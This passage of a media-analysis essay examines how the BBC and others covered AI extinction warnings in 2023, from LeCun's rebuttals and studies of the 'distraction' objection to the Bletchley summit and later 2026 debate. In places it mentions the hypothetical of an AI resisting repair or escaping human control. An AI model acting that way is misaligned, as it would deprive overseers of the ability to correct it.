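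The turbojet comparison is a good answer to anyone who says safety is impossible because nobody can describe it yet. It is weaker against the argument about sub-goals, because a faulty jet engine does not try to stop mechanics from repairing it. LeCun's answer depended on people finding the fault first. Kahn (2023), who was at the event, reports in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that LeCun was confident people are "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in isolation. This is a prediction about how companies behave under competition, and LeCun's expertise in neural networks does not make him an authority on that.

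He also thought that people were wrong to picture future AI as large language models. He agreed that these models were unreliable and hard to control, but predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon them for something better. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems are still built on large language models.

LeCun also had a commercial interest in the debate. He accused companies that favoured licences for training very large models of trying to squash competition from open-source developers, and Kahn pointed out that Meta had firmly sided with open source by giving away many of its most advanced models. The BBC's report of 30 May mentions that LeCun "also works at Meta" but not what Meta stood to lose from regulation. Both sides therefore had commercial interests, but this does not show which side was right.

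His later career is some evidence that he was not just repeating the company line. Fortune (2025) reported his planned departure after a reorganisation at Meta, and his views have not softened since. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, published in May 2026, quotes him calling extinction fears not only wrong but "extremely destructive", because they had left some school students depressed. He advised people to ignore AI chief executives, who have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. He has a vested interest too, as he is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to those products. Bengio has not moved closer to LeCun's view, and The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his warning that the threat could arrive within a decade.

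### Does talk of extinction distract?

Most of the other critics the BBC quoted argued about where attention should go, rather than about what machines would do, as LeCun had. Narayanan said that disaster scenarios had drawn attention away from near-term harms. In the article on Bengio, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said society should concentrate on "very concrete harms" such as bias and predictive policing instead of a hypothetical risk. This distraction objection soon spread beyond the BBC. In an editorial that June, the scientific journal Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

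Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made a harsher version of this criticism in a tweet that CJR quoted. She accused the companies of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft and heavy energy use. Her charge is about motive, so it could be true even if the public was not distracted. Researchers can test the simpler charge that people who hear about extinction lose interest in present harms.

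Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They assigned participants to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter, though not every study included all three questions.

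The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. In the third study, all four groups thought bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than an existential disaster.

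One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the third study, which tried to repeat the result, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. But the third study used only Americans. The second was the only one with British participants, and the paper does not report their answers separately, so the question is less settled for a British audience like the BBC's than the paper's title suggests. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news item, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

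The experiments also differ from what BBC readers experienced in 2023. Participants saw five headlines of one kind in a single sitting, while a BBC reader might have seen stories about extinction over several months. The BBC's reports on the statement and on Bengio also covered bias and misinformation, so somebody who clicked on an extinction headline read about present harms as well, which may have affected what they took away. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI, whereas talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public.

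Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which is not obviously a limited resource. The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms is more plausible for resources that are limited, such as front-page space, research money or a minister's time. A voter can keep worrying about biased software while the government moves its staff and budget to something else.

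## The government's turn to AI safety and the Bletchley Park summit, June to November

In 2023 the UK government began to move staff and money towards the most extreme risks of AI, though there was little sign of this in the plans it announced in March. On the 29th, the day the BBC first reported the pause letter, ministers published a White Paper on regulating AI, a formal statement of the policy they meant to follow. According to the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*, ministers wanted existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive to apply existing laws to AI in their own fields, without new powers. The reporter listed bias, misinformation, lost jobs and threats to privacy, but did not mention extinction. In the same article, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, objected that the plan created no new legal obligations.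 Simon Elliott, a lawyer, thought it made the UK "an outlier".

Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The three executives promised to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100m. Six days later, all three signed the extinction statement.

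In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, and in October an AI Safety Institute, which would take over from the taskforce. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The extinction statement may have hurried him, but he was already discussing the subject at the May meeting, before the statement came out. He kept to the White Paper's position that no new regulator was needed, but added a group of specialists inside government who would test AI models themselves.

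### Two advisers in June

At the start of June the BBC interviewed Marc Warner, who ran Faculty AI and sat on the AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government. The article was headlined *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*. Warner made the milder claim that some AGI systems might eventually have to be banned, and that governments should make the decision. Nothing in the article suggests that ministers were considering a ban, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have thought they were.

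Warner argued that humans dominate the planet mainly because of their intelligence, and that if they build something at least as clever as themselves, nobody can give a good scientific reason why it should be safe. He admitted that this did not make disaster certain. His argument puts the burden of proof on developers, much as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. It will not persuade people who doubt that AGI is coming, or who think, as LeCun told journalists later that month, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Still, Warner gave BBC readers more reason to worry than the extinction statement had. He also described AGI correctly, a month after a BBC reporter had given ChatGPT as an example of it.

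Warner wanted governments to limit compute, the processing power developers use. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and developers have generally made models more capable by using more of them. A regulator could therefore set a ceiling on compute without first working out which models are dangerous. The chips are also fairly easy to track. In a discussion that October at Chatham House, an international affairs think tank in London, Bengio said that only about three companies in the world could make the chips and fewer than a handful could train the largest systems. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed ceiling would gradually let through the systems it was meant to stop. The BBC article includes no figure for the ceiling and nobody who questions whether it would work.

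The reporter was fairly open about Warner's interests, telling readers that he had signed the extinction statement, that someone from Faculty had just discussed AI with a minister in Downing Street, and that the company called itself OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers use ChatGPT safely. This was better disclosure than the BBC had given about Sam Altman a few days earlier. But under the sub-heading "Political connections", the BBC wrote only that the company's connections had "attracted scrutiny". It named no politician, party or complaint, so readers were given a reason to be suspicious but could not judge whether the suspicion was justified.

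Warner's commercial interests are clearer, though mixed. A strict ceiling on compute could have hurt OpenAI, but his company sold help with using AI safely, so when he predicted that the UK could gain a competitive advantage from safety, he was also describing his own business.

The article does not name the sceptics it cites. "Some say" that worry about AGI distracts from bias in existing tools, and "others say" that too much regulation would put off investors. Warner answers each objection immediately by talking about aeroplanes. He says that people want cars and aeroplanes to be safe, and that an aeroplane is no use unless its engines work. Neither objection addresses his main claim that AGI would be dangerous. An article about one man's opinions need not be a debate, but the reporter could have asked him a harder question about the aeroplane comparison, since engineers made flying safe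 partly by studying crashes, and nobody would be left to study an AGI disaster that killed everyone.

Matt Clifford, the only outside commentator in the BBC's May report on Hinton, was by now advising Sunak on the taskforce. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his 5 June interview with TalkTV, in which he separated two dangers that the BBC had listed together in its disaster scenarios on 30 May. He said that within about two years AI might help people carry out biological or cyber attacks that could kill "many humans – not all humans". The existential danger, he said, would come from creating an intelligence greater than our own. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero".

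Clifford then complained that headlines about the interview did not reflect his views, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. Bengio had a similar grievance against the BBC. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Clifford was later appointed one of two representatives for the summit. The BBC had used him in early May as an independent voice on Hinton's warning, and could not have known then that he would end the year helping to run the government's response.

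### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak set out the government's position at the Royal Society in London a week before the summit. The transcript, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), lists the dangers of chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Loss of control over a "super intelligence" comes last, as the most unlikely but most extreme case. He then read out the extinction statement and immediately told people they did not need to lose sleep over it.

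The two remarks are compatible, because Sunak reasoned that the risk was uncertain and unlikely but that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. How much they should do depends on how unlikely it is, and he gave no estimate. He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, which put the doubters' case more bluntly than most of the critics quoted by the BBC had.

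He also said that governments had to take the risk seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning about it. But he would not leave them "marking their own homework", since they were competing to build the best models quickly and did not always understand what their models could do. He therefore accepted the companies' warnings about the danger but did not rely on them to assess their own products. This distinction is reasonable up to a point. Companies have an obvious motive to hide faults in their products, but they also have a less obvious motive to say that those products might kill everybody.

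The AI Safety Institute would examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. But Sunak refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The companies had given the government access to their models voluntarily, and he announced no power to require continued access or to block the release of a model that failed a test.

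### How the BBC prepared its readers

Shortly before the summit, the BBC published an analysis headlined *Can Rishi Sunak's big summit save us from AI nightmare?* It opens with leading experts' disagreement over whether AI will save humanity or destroy it. A few paragraphs later, critics argue that the summit should deal with more immediate problems, including energy use and jobs. The named critic is Gina Neff, who ran an AI centre at the University of Cambridge. To support her, the writer cites a friend's marketing company, where one person checking ChatGPT's copy had replaced five copywriters, and a study predicting that within four years AI might use as much energy as a country the size of the Netherlands.

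The writer was less careful in describing the summit's subject. The article defines frontier AI as the most advanced systems, "which don't currently exist". The government's definition covered models that matched the most advanced ones then available as well as models that exceeded them, so it included GPT-4. The mistake made the summit sound more speculative than it was, which made Neff's criticism look stronger.

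Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, had said at Chatham House that week that the discussion tended to become "quite dystopian and sci-fi quite quickly". Existential threat was "part of the story", she said, but many more mundane harms would arrive before "the killer robots turn up". She asked how people could challenge a decision made by an AI tool, and described a 14-year-old boy who was in trouble at school because his teachers thought ChatGPT had written his essay. She had also just watched Microsoft's new office assistant make a presentation in 43 seconds and wondered what would be left for the people who did that work.

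Kleinman's remarks show more directly than most records how a senior BBC journalist ranked the dangers, though they were one editor's spoken remarks and didn't dismiss extinction. But robots are a poor summary of the argument, which is about software pursuing the wrong goal and doesn't require robots. In the same discussion, Bengio explained that nobody knew how to build an AI system that would reliably behave as intended. The BBC's preview quotes him from that event only on licensing frontier models and starting with small steps.

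### The report from Bletchley Park

The summit began on 1 November, and the BBC's report that day was headed *Rishi Sunak: AI firms cannot 'mark their own homework'*. It was based on Kleinman's interview with Sunak in Downing Street, and opens with him saying that monitoring the risks of AI is too important to leave to big technology companies. By now the BBC was asking who should check the companies, a question that applies both to extinction risk and to more immediate harms, such as a faulty medical program.

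The article raises the issue but hardly presses Sunak on it. He told the BBC that "governments or external people" had to do the testing and that many companies had already shared models before release. The article does not say whether a company could refuse, or what would happen if the testers found something alarming. Under the plan he had described at the Royal Society, the government would assess the models but could not reject any. On the summit's second day, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined eleven signatories on the government side in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement about working together on tests. China was not among the signatories, although it had signed the summit's main declaration.

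Extinction comes up late in the BBC's report, and only because Elon Musk had mentioned it the day before. The reporter added, "But many experts consider warnings like this overblown." In the BBC's report of 30 May, a nearly identical sentence introduced comments from three named critics. No such comments follow it here, so readers got neither Musk's reasons for the warning nor anyone's reasons for disagreeing with him.

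The article quotes an academic, Caitlin Bentley of King's College London, who called the declaration an "important milestone" and wanted more spending on AI education. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, comes closest to a challenge, saying that leaders must address the "full spectrum" of risks and mentioning faulty healthcare algorithms and biased facial recognition.

### What the governments signed

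Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The BBC reported that the risks in it "include potential breaches to privacy and the displacement of jobs". The declaration does mention privacy, and it lists employment among the areas of daily life where AI poses risks. But the signatories used their strongest language for frontier AI, which they said had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does something its makers did not want.

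The BBC's summary seriously erred in leaving all of this out, although further down it did list bio-terrorism and cyber-attacks among the summit's priorities. In May the BBC had put extinction in a headline based on a 22-word statement, most of whose signatories held no public office. Yet it told readers about privacy and jobs when the governments of the United States and China signed a warning of catastrophe in November.

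The declaration is much weaker than the extinction statement. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and its term "catastrophic" could describe an attack that killed thousands. Governments that doubted the risk of extinction could therefore sign it without difficulty. The signatories promised to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

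### Objections to the summit's focus

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) published its main passages. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks, while algorithms were already getting people fired and police forces were using discredited software to predict crime. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems.

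The distraction objection is more convincing here than when applied to the public's worries, because the summit had only around 100 guests and lasted two days. The letter's organisers wanted some of those places, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that does not make their complaint wrong. The BBC's report from the first day, two days after the letter was published, did not mention it, although Neff had made a similar point in the preview.

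Katie O'Donovan, Google UK's director of public policy, partly defended the summit's narrow agenda at Chatham House. She saw arguments on both sides and said UK regulators were already dealing with AI that people used every day. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had spoken earlier, doubted that regulators had the capacity to do so and thought the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". But Bennett also expected that she and Bengio would want many of the same outcomes, because testers who understand a model better can look for everyday and catastrophic faults together.

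Opinion afterwards was mixed. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, feared that it suited frontier developers to "mystify non-specialists" (King's College London, *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Ciaran Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, thought the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, pointed to the guests Sunak had attracted and his success in including China, but doubted that voters would notice.

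### Musk at Lancaster House

On the evening of 2 November Sunak interviewed Musk for about 40 minutes at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. British political journalists were scathing. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* quotes Sam Coates of Sky News, who called the interview "one of the maddest events I've ever covered" and complained of softball questions. Sunak had said two days earlier that Musk could bring something valuable to the conversation, but Musk also owned xAI, one of the companies Sunak's new institute hoped to test.

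The BBC published a video with the headline *'There will come a point when no job is needed'*. In two sentences of accompanying text, it told readers that journalists could not ask questions but guests from the technology industry could, and that Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage. The disclosure is exemplary because it is brief and lets anyone see that the politician who arranged the event also controlled the pictures.

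The headline is Musk's prediction about work, though he had warned of human extinction that same week. Both ideas rest on his expectation that AI would become smarter than the smartest human, and a machine that can do every job better than people is also what Warner and Hinton feared. BBC editors chose the consequence that viewers could most easily picture. They may simply have thought it was the newest thing he said in a long conversation, since his view on extinction was already known.

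### The institute and the argument since

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The new name suits the weapons and cyber-attacks at the top of Sunak's list better than the biased software he had also promised to examine.

The extinction claim returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI do what people intend, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

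The extinction statement of May 2023 gave no probability or date, and Hinton had left Google before he spoke freely. Hubinger, by contrast, gave a probability and a date while still working for a company that builds the technology. Axios describes the debate as esoteric until then, which is hard to reconcile with the BBC's headlines three years earlier, although those headlines did not cause a reaction on this scale.

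Numerical estimates made the claim more vivid but not much easier to check. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the highest being 99.99%, from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10% to 25%. Musk's figure was around 20%, though in May 2023 the BBC had quoted him as putting the chance of annihilation "close to zero". LeCun still thought it much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton, who has given a figure himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

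Axios also told its readers about the limits of current systems, information of a kind the BBC's readers had lacked in 2023. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the scientific review Sunak had proposed before Bletchley, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That finding does not cover what later systems might do within Hubinger's decade. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that Coxon had not told people what to do about the risk.
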